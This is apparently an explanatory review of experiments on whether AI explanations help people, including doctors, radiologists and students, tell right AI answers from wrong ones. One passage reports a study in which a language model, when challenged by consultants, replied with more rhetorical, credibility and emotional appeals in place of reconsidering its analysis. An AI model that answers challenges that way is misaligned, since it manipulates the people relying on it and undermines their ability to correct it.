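In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation lowered false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. Raw reasoning widened the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers as much as two-sided arguments did. People who read the summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations and raw reasoning persuade without informing, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's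 judgment.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown two-sided arguments, which could make these arguments preferable where accepting a wrong answer does the most harm. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, and the paper's main text reports no significance tests. By a rough calculation, two gaps measured this way could differ by up to 19 points by chance. The results are therefore too imprecise to rank the four kinds of explanation, and even their apparent advantage over no explanation is uncertain.

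Participants rated the argument for the answer helpful 83% of the time and the raw reasoning only 56.5% of the time. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the raw reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). Some readers may have taken confused reasoning as a sign that something was wrong, as readers did with self-contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If so, training a model to write more smoothly could remove a useful warning sign, as seems to have happened with the arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading task. However, participants rated the explanations after judging the answers, so they may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

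Flaws in reasoning are difficult to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. Those who agreed and trusted more detected fewer errors. Agreement may have made them read less carefully, or missing the errors may have led them to agree.

### Explanations written to persuade

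If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive wording should make people accept more wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a preregistered test of this idea with 320 online participants. Half predicted whether people in US census data earned above a threshold, and half whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw the relevant facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Some saw no explanation, and the others read one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

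Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.44), but explanations affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). Unexpectedly, neutral explanations produced the clearest increase, and the effect weakened when the wording became extreme. People given the extreme version also took longer to decide. The presence of an explanation seems to have mattered more than how strongly it was worded, which fits the earlier research on empty reasons better than a simple theory that stronger rhetoric persuades more.

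People followed the AI's right predictions more often than its wrong ones in every condition, but the extra reliance in the explanation groups came largely from people following wrong predictions. This would explain why accuracy stayed about the same even though people followed the AI more and it was right more often than not. The comparison was exploratory and needs to be replicated.

An explanation's length may affect people much as the mere presence of reasons does. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, which had 301 participants according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade report from iStart, describes the same general pattern among evaluators screening real entries to a social-impact competition run through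 MIT Solve. Recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding narrative explanations made them follow the AI more and challenge it less when it was wrong, and did not improve outcomes.

Asking a model to defend its answer may not help people tell whether the answer is right. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged a model's analysis, it responded with more arguments and more appeals to credibility and emotion instead of reconsidering.

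### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite patterns in two tasks. The participants were university students with scientific and technical backgrounds, who were paid for each correct answer. In the first task, RAVEN matrices, they chose which of eight panels completed the pattern in a grid of shapes. In the second, they answered LSAT questions with four options.

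In the first experiment, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. Explanations made students more confident but not more accurate, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on whether the AI was right. With 27 participants, however, they could have missed a moderate benefit.

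The second experiment split 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten visual puzzles. One group worked unaided and was right 24.6% of the time. The other four saw answers from an AI that was right on six of the puzzles. One of these groups saw only the answers, while the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option. A third experiment gave 80 other students ten LSAT questions, again with an AI that was right on six. This experiment replaced the heat maps with short explanations based on a commercial test-preparation guide.

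Cohen and colleagues report "error recovery", which is how often students chose the right answer when the AI's answer was wrong. A student who rejected the AI's answer but chose another wrong option doesn't count as recovering, so a recovery rate of 16% doesn't mean that students accepted 84% of the wrong answers.

| Task | Support | Student right when AI right | Student right when AI wrong | Overall accuracy |
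|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Written AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the visual task, students who saw probabilities recovered from more than twice as many errors as those who read explanations. The paper's first version called the difference in recovery highly significant, but it reported the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy. In the current version, the difference across the four groups with AI support narrowly misses significance (p = .055). The researchers also dropped the "Persuasion Paradox" title. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) dates the revision to 18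 August 2026 and gives the new title as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*.

That comparison also calls for caution because the researchers chose each group's puzzles separately, to keep the AI right on exactly six of ten. The written explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a smaller network trained on these puzzles. The four puzzles that Claude got wrong may have been harder for people than the four that DCNet got wrong. If so, recovery would differ between the groups even if explanations had no effect.

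The LSAT result looks stronger. Explanations from ChatGPT-5 raised students' accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone, and students improved both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, as defenders of explanation predict. The accuracy differences were highly significant. The evidence on recovery is less secure because the paper again gives the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, so the p-value for recovery may be a copying error.

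### Why explanations did best on the LSAT

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suited the LSAT task. An LSAT question is a short written argument, so if an explanation claims that the argument confuses a cause with a coincidence, the student can check by rereading the passage. A written explanation of a visual puzzle might claim that the shapes rotate by one position in each row. To check that, the student has to turn the words back into a picture, which takes effort, and someone who already finds the explanation plausible has little to gain from doing so.

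This cannot be the whole reason, because the expert explanations were also in words and raised accuracy much less. A difference in the prompts may be another reason. For the LSAT, the researchers asked the model for a sentence or two on each of the four options, but for the visual puzzles they asked it to explain only its preferred choice. Unlike someone given an explanation of only one option, a student reading about all four could compare the case for the AI's answer with the case for the others, and might notice that another option fitted the passage better.

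The tasks also differed in other ways. In the visual task, Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, and the researchers sometimes had to supply the numbers, so its explanations may have been worse. DCNet often spread its probabilities across several options in that task, which could alert a student to doubt, whereas ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the LSAT. This would explain why probabilities worked poorly on the LSAT, regardless of how people read explanations.

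Bansal and colleagues had also tried explaining the AI's two best answers to LSAT questions, and found no clear gain over showing its confidence. Explaining the alternatives may therefore help only if the explanations are good enough to expose a mistake. An experiment could test this by giving people the same questions and the same model's answers, and varying only whether the explanation covers the chosen option or every option.

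### Which results really conflict

Differences in what the studies compared explain some of the disagreement. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, an explanation replaced the article, and people accepted far more wrong answers. In *Show me the evidence*, people kept the documents, and explanations had no detectable effect on acceptance. The same explanations could produce both results, because a summary that omits the decisive sentence does much more harm when readers can't find that sentence in the source.

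The apparent benefit in Palod and colleagues' experiment fits this too. Participants who saw only the answer accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. They had almost no other way to judge the answers, so even a poor explanation could help. In the census and student experiment, people already had the relevant facts and were following right predictions more often than wrong ones. An explanation that mostly restated those facts added little, but it could still make the prediction seem better supported.

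The response options also affected the results. Irons and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct, so rejecting it meant saying it was wrong. Warren and colleagues offered "do more research", which let participants express mild doubt without penalty. A judge or engineer who has to decide the same afternoon may not have that option, and might accept more of the AI's wrong answers than people did in the fact-checking study.

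The LSAT findings are harder to reconcile. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept wrong advice more often, while Cohen and colleagues found that students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected more of its errors than students who saw only its answers. Newer models' explanations may give people more to check. The later result could also depend on the ten questions used, since each group had only 20 students and the AI made the same four mistakes for all of them. If its explanations happened to reveal two of those mistakes clearly, the share of errors students corrected would rise sharply.

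These experiments suggest that giving reasons does not in itself help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In several of them, people accepted more wrong answers or became more confident without becoming more accurate. The experiments also suggest that explanations can do more than persuade, because the LSAT explanations improved students' answers and similar examples helped non-experts. The helpful explanations all gave people something to compare with the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues' findings on the effort of checking are consistent with this. Doctors can also draw on a patient's history and their own training, so in principle they should be better able to make that comparison than the participants here.

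## What doctors and patients do with explained diagnoses

A doctor who reads that a mole has an irregular border knows how much that matters for the diagnosis, but a patient may only be able to see that the border is irregular. If this difference determines how explanations affect people, the same explanation of a wrong diagnosis should help doctors reject the diagnosis and lead patients to accept it. Experiments with medical images support the prediction about patients better than the one about doctors.

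*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. Its abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, gives the same participant numbers and much the same findings as the 2025 preprint, with one change concerning the order in which people saw the AI's answer.

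### Lay people judging moles

Each lay participant judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Beforehand, they read a short tutorial on warning signs such as asymmetry and uneven colour. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about exactly ten of the 12 (83.3%), close to its usual accuracy. About half the participants answered alone first, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their answers.

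One group saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. The others also saw a heat map, three similar images, or a short written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. GPT-4V was not involved in the diagnosis. The researchers gave it the AI's answer, right or wrong, and prompted it to list the visible reasons for that answer.

| What people saw with the diagnosis | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
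|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a Digital Health Insights report on the published version, also gives the figures 13.4, 21.1 and 14.6.

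Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Tested separately, neither effect differed significantly from that of a bare diagnosis (p = 0.183 for the gain and 0.108 for the loss). But the total gap between the gain and the loss was significantly larger with written explanations (34.5 points) than with a bare diagnosis (23.2 points, p = 0.032). The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations made people depend more on the AI than of the exact size of either effect.

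Wrong advice had more room to change accuracy than right advice did, so 21.1 being larger than 13.4 doesn't mean that people followed wrong advice more readily. Participants working alone were right about 70% of the time. If that held for both sets of images, right advice could correct only 30 answers in every 100, while wrong advice could turn 70 from right to wrong. On that assumption, right advice corrected a net 45% of mistakes with a written explanation and 29% without one. Wrong advice reversed a net 30% of correct answers with an explanation and 21% without. Explanations raised both rates, as critics predict, but the figures don't show that people became worse at telling good advice from bad. If the images the AI got wrong were also hard for people, the two increases would be closer in size.

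One example shows why a lay reader might believe a wrong explanation. The AI labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that one half did not match the other. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features and usually cited ambiguous ones that were partly present or hard to see. A lay reader can check only that the mole is lopsided. They don't know how many harmless moles are lopsided too, so they may not realise that this is weak evidence of cancer.

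Lay people also benefited from explanations that experts thought poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, though they agreed only moderately. Among the poorly rated explanations, written ones raised accuracy about 9 points more than similar images and about 11 points more than heat maps when the AI was right. This resembles the earlier research on empty reasons. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between how confident people felt and whether they were right.

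Xu and colleagues suggest that similar images may be safer for the public because they invite comparison, but every image shown had the same label as the AI's diagnosis. Someone whose harmless mole the AI had called melanoma would see three melanomas that resembled it and no harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell slightly more with these images than with the diagnosis alone, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Showing the closest matches from both categories would give people a fairer comparison, but the experiment did not test this.

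### How accurate the AI has to be

The overall result depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is its accuracy, written explanations change people's accuracy by

13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) points.

At 83.3%, this gives 11.2 − 3.5 = 7.7 points, the observed gain. The same calculation for a bare diagnosis gives 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*), or about 4.7 points. Subtracting one formula from the other shows what the explanation adds:

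4.8*p* − 6.5(1 − *p*).

This reaches zero when *p* is about 57.5%. Below that, people would do better with a diagnosis alone than with an explained one, provided they reacted to a less accurate AI in the same way. They might not, since noticing frequent mistakes could make them more suspicious.

By that point, though, the AI would already be doing harm. On the same assumption, a diagnosis with an explanation is better than using no AI only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time, and a diagnosis without one only if it is right more than about 63% of the time. A designer who cared only about average accuracy would therefore either show the explanation or switch the AI off, however accurate the AI was.

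Whether to show the explanation depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the AI is 83.3% accurate, adding the explanation produces, for every 100 images, about 4 more correct answers where the AI is right and about 1.1 more mistakes where it is wrong. A bare diagnosis would be safer if each extra mistake did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each extra correct answer prevented. That could easily happen if the AI's errors were mostly missed melanomas and its successes mostly prevented needless worry.

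In the experiment, across all kinds of support, AI help raised lay people's accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points but on melanomas by only 0.5, which is indistinguishable from no change. They made fewer false alarms but did not detectably catch more cancers, which gives some reason for concern. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi attributes the overall improvement to people relying on a model that happened to be very good.

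A convincing wrong answer may also make a later appointment harder. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes a patient who arrives certain of an AI's wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to work out what is wrong and also talk the patient out of the AI's answer. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because none of its participants went on to see a doctor. Xu would prefer health chatbots to help patients arrive with observations and questions, and to tell them plainly when they shouldn't rely on an answer.

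### Primary care doctors and skin disease

The doctors had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without the patient's history or an examination. Most images showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and the rest showed 30 other conditions. The AI was right about 9.5 of every 12 images on average, but only because the researchers had selected the images to produce that rate. In earlier tests on the main diseases, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on each disease) was 47.8%, so doctors using it in a clinic would probably see many more mistakes.

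Working alone, the doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first for 11.5% of images. AI help raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was largest with a diagnosis alone (25.8 points) and smallest with written explanations (17.7), though this difference was not significant. Lay people showed the reverse pattern. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever type of AI output they saw.

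Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resisted the AI's errors. Zewe reports Xu's explanation that a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's reasons with her training, while a lay person uses those reasons to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't establish it, because the doctors' accuracy was already so low that it couldn't fall much. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the doctor first diagnoses psoriasis, and the AI wrongly suggests lymphoma. If the doctor switches to the AI's answer, she has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same because her first answer was also wrong.

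Only cases in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong can show whether bad advice made her abandon a correct diagnosis. About half of the 153 doctors gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and each saw about two and a half wrong AI diagnoses on average. If their first answers were correct for 11.5% of those images, there were roughly 22 such cases, or five or six for each kind of support. That is far too few to tell whether written explanations protect doctors, mislead them or do neither.

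The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if their answers were correct only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who reported knowing more about skin disease (p = 0.005). Columbia DBMI presents the comparison with students as evidence that clinical experience protects against deferring to the AI.

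This measure does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. A doctor who ignored the AI completely, and was right about 11.5% of images, would have about a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing all of the two or three images the AI got wrong. She would then usually count as deferential. People who know more will look less deferential on this measure even if they follow the AI just as often. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants did worse before they saw the AI's advice, since people who know less are more likely to count as deferential.

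Doctors' confidence provides better evidence that they made some use of explanations. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 among doctors who saw written explanations and 0.084 among doctors working without AI. Even when the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy more closely with written explanations than with the other kinds of support. This could be valuable in practice, because a doctor who senses she may be wrong can order a test or refer the patient to a specialist. But the eight versions of the experiment had only about 19 doctors each, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

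Xu and colleagues also looked for images on which people and the AI performed very differently. The AI tended to do better when signs of disease were subtle, while people tended to do better when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. A doctor who knew this could be more suspicious of the AI in unusual cases. But the researchers drew the pattern from a handful of examples and did not test whether telling doctors about it would improve their decisions.

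### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Explanations seemed much more useful to specialists in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The researchers gave 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching series to 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words.

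One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which was prompted differently for each group. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a brief reason for each, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table's figures for the list count only its first diagnosis.

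| Output | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Matched the model when it was right | Matched the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that clearly improved on working without AI (p = 0.001). It also beat the answer alone by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the list by 9.7 (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

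Their figures support this conclusion only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw the bare answer. There is no sign that the reasoning helped them catch more errors. They did agree with correct diagnoses more often, which improved their accuracy.

The quality of the reasoning seems to have made little difference to whether radiologists agreed with a diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% if it contained a mistake. If they had been judging the diagnosis by the steps, mistakes should have made them agree less often. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis and paid less attention to the explanation.

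These comparisons are imprecise. The model was wrong in only four of the 20 step-by-step cases, so the 30.4% comes from about 92 judgments on four patients. The patients it misdiagnosed also differed partly between formats. Nobody recorded the radiologists' own diagnoses before they saw the model's, so some who matched the model may have reached the same diagnosis alone.

### Better explanations or better answers

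Part of the advantage probably came from more accurate answers. Asking a language model to reason step by step can make it more accurate, and here GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right that way, compared with 15 when it gave only an answer. Even if the radiologists ignored the reasoning, one more correct answer could raise their accuracy by up to 5 points, which is most of the 7.2-point difference.

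Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the bare answer (p = 0.016). But when they kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, its advantage was no longer significant. On those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the bare answer and 95.8% with the list, which was the least useful format overall. Radiologists without AI scored 77.6%.

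The second test is weaker than it looks. The percentages come from eight of the 20 cases, and scores this high suggest that the model was right about most or all of them. Such cases leave little room for improvement and can't show whether the model's reasoning helps people catch its errors. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that the test removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. The groups had only 23 to 30 radiologists each, so differences in skill could also have affected the results. After adjustment for experience and similar characteristics, the advantage over the bare answer was no longer significant at the 5% level.

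A cleaner experiment would keep the diagnoses fixed and vary only the explanations. Xu and colleagues did this with the primary care doctors by having GPT-4V explain diagnoses that another model had already made. Those doctors gained no more from diagnoses with written explanations than from diagnoses alone. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because asking the model for reasons could improve the diagnosis only in the radiologists' study. If the radiologists gained because the model's answers were better, a hospital could get most of that gain by having the model reason step by step and showing only the conclusion.

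The model alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. Someone who copied the step-by-step diagnoses would have scored 80% and beaten the average radiologist who read them. The census predictions had the same problem.

The study doesn't show that hospitals should remove radiologists from the decision, because it used short teaching cases, whereas a practising radiologist can compare earlier scans or telephone the doctor who ordered the new one. It also counted every mistake equally and did not measure harm to patients. Some of the published cases may have been in GPT-4's training data, which would make it perform better on them than on new patients. The researchers checked for this by having GPT-4 complete shortened case descriptions. They found little sign of memorisation but could not rule it out.

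### Why a list of possibilities did badly

The poor result for the list is surprising because doctors routinely consider several diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, always in first or second place. Radiologists who saw the list did little better than those without AI, and when its first diagnosis was wrong, they usually gave it anyway.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses seems complete. They cite research showing that people underestimate how much is missing from fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. One of their cases shows how this could mislead a radiologist. A 59-year-old woman had been blind in one eye for several years. Scans showed a mass in that eye socket and others in her liver, and the correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step answer gave melanoma that had begun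 in the eye and spread, and connected it with the years of blindness. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

This may also help explain why written explanations worked well on the law-school questions, where the model commented on every option. Comparing all four options is a sound method when one of them has to be right, but a list of diagnoses may not include the correct one.

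### Other evidence from clinicians

Two studies gave dermatologists explanations that described a mole in their own clinical terms. One of them, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, reports that these explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. These increases do not show that the dermatologists made better use of the system's advice.

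The later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose modestly, from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations as well (p = 0.013). Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles, so the dermatologists could not have raised it just by calling more moles cancerous. But they could have raised it by following a good AI more often, as Dr Brown did. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

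*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) is an older experiment that tested the effect of bad advice more directly. Clinicians received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and predictions from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, high enough to fall substantially, unlike that of the doctors judging skin disease. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with image-based explanations lowered it by 9.1, a difference that was not significant. Despite their training, the clinicians did not reliably use the explanations to recognize wrong predictions.

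Doctors may not learn from experience which advice to distrust. The 223 physicians that Vinas and colleagues (2026) studied did not learn from contrary outcomes. Doctors outside an experiment have other reasons to follow or reject an AI, such as how the decision would look in a malpractice case.

The two studies with language-model explanations are also limited because they used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their explanations for the remaining ones may be more convincing, so these results can't show how well doctors would catch those mistakes.

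### Seeing the AI's answer first

A doctor can check an AI's answer against her own diagnosis only if she has already made one. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, about half the participants saw the AI's answer together with the image, then reconsidered with the answer hidden. According to the preprint's abstract, this order led to worse outcomes for both lay people and doctors when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, as listed by Stanford University, makes the more cautious claim that seeing the AI's answer first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

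Caution about the effect of seeing the AI first is justified. Final accuracy differed by 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 among doctors depending on whether they saw the AI first, and neither difference was significant. The share of people classed as deferential was 8.4 points higher among lay people who saw the AI first, and 19 points higher among doctors who saw written explanations first. Neither increase was significant after adjustment, and both rely on a measure that does not distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. Columbia DBMI nevertheless describes clinicians who saw the AI first as noticeably more likely to defer to it, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

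Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and some designers have built interfaces that require users to answer first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy significantly when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and had little effect afterwards.

Both findings could be true. An early suggestion may influence a doctor more than a later one, which helps her when the suggestion is right and harms her when it is wrong. Whether she should see it before or after making her own diagnosis would then depend on how often the AI is right and how good her judgment is without it. Working out every case alone first also uses up much of the time the AI could have saved her.

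## When checking an answer costs less than working it out

An AI saves a doctor time only if she can check its answer faster than she could work it out herself. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. A doctor deciding one case would therefore gain little from learning how the AI reasoned unless that also helped her check whether the answer was right.

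### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Two of their examples use highlighted text. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that gives his birthplace, so the user can check the answer by reading one sentence. In the second, the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but a reader who looked only at the highlights would miss that. To check the AI's answer, she would have to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her.

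Fok and Weld compared their idea with published experiments covering 29 decision tasks. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, the combination did better than either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. This clear split calls for some caution because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and the results were already public. Using raters who didn't know the results would be a stronger test.

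Even an AI that is usually wrong can help if people can check its answers. In another of their examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone can keep the AI's correct answers and work out the rest, which raises their accuracy to 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone reaches 55%. The gains are small because the AI is seldom right, but its mistakes do no harm.

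Many checks work only when the AI reports that it found something. A program that reports a broken wrist can mark the crack on the X-ray for a doctor to check, but if it reports no break, she has to search the whole image. Other answers depend on a comparison. Suppose an AI says which of three exits from a maze is nearest and draws only the route to that exit. A person can't tell from the drawing whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that people would do well only if the AI drew the shortest route to all three. They did not test this, but it fits the LSAT experiment in which the most helpful explanations covered every option.

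No explanation lets a judge check a prediction such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. The judge can rely only on how accurate the program has been in tests.

### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how people respond to its explanations. Across five studies, 731 online participants worked out which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the studies, a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully would find the mistake.

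In small mazes (10 × 10 squares) and medium ones (25 × 25), the drawn route did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes (50 × 50), which take much more effort to solve, people accepted wrong answers less often when they saw the route. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Participants who received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right", accepted more wrong answers than those who saw it drawn, and did no better than those who received no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace each step through the maze themselves. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and participants accepted no wrong answers. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong answers each, so this result would still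 occur about one time in ten if the true rate of accepting wrong answers were 5%.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The last study measured how much pay people would give up to see the AI's route. On a scale of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

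Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice, because people skip a check when it takes too much effort for the benefit. This could be why explanations failed in some earlier experiments. Reading an argument about an LSAT question may take about as much effort as answering the question, so Bansal and colleagues' participants had little to gain from reading closely.

However, the maze tasks were especially favourable to explanations. A line through a wall is an obvious error even to a non-expert, whereas a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis may contain no such obvious error. The researchers deliberately used ideal explanations and acknowledge that the results may not carry over to imperfect ones or to high-stakes decisions.

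### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule puts the trade-off into numbers. Let *q* be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an engineer uses an AI to prepare orders for parts. A wrong order costs $2,000, and checking an order takes $40 of her time and catches 60% of errors. If the AI gets 5% of orders wrong, the expected benefit of checking one order is 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60, which is more than the check costs. If a better AI gets only 2% wrong, the benefit falls to $24, which is less than the check costs. Checking is worth the cost only when the error rate is above about 3.3%.

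With the old AI, the engineer caught three of the five errors in every 100 orders, and two wrong orders went out. With the new AI she checks nothing, and two still go out. If the new AI got 3% wrong, three would go out, but the total cost would still fall from $8,000 to $6,000 because she no longer spends $4,000 on checking. So she can act reasonably and still let more errors through than she did with a worse AI.

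If we judge case by case, she has over-relied on each bad order. Fok and Weld prefer a standard called strategy-graded reliance, under which a person relies appropriately if they follow whichever side is more likely to be right, given what they know at the time. By that standard, she may have done nothing wrong.

When mistakes cost more, checking pays at lower error rates. If a wrong order cost $20,000, checking would pay at any error rate above about 0.33%. The engineer can also check selectively. An AI that is wrong on 2% of orders overall might be wrong on 20% of those for unusual materials, where a check would save an expected $240 even at the lower cost per mistake. To choose which orders to check, she needs to know how the AI performs on different kinds of order. If she stops checking altogether, she will stop collecting that information and may not notice when a software update raises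 the error rate.

The rule assumes that a check never does harm, but people sometimes reject correct answers. At the 5% error rate, checking leaves the engineer $20 better off per order. If checking also leads her to reject 3% of correct orders, at a cost of $500 each, she loses about $14 of that.

Checking an answer is also harder for some people than for others. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. They point out that expensive mobile data, unreliable connections and a shortage of local reference sources all make answers harder to verify. Language models also tend to contain less information about these places, so the users whose answers most need checking may find it hardest to check them. Among those who reported unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others.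 The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show how many errors people caught.

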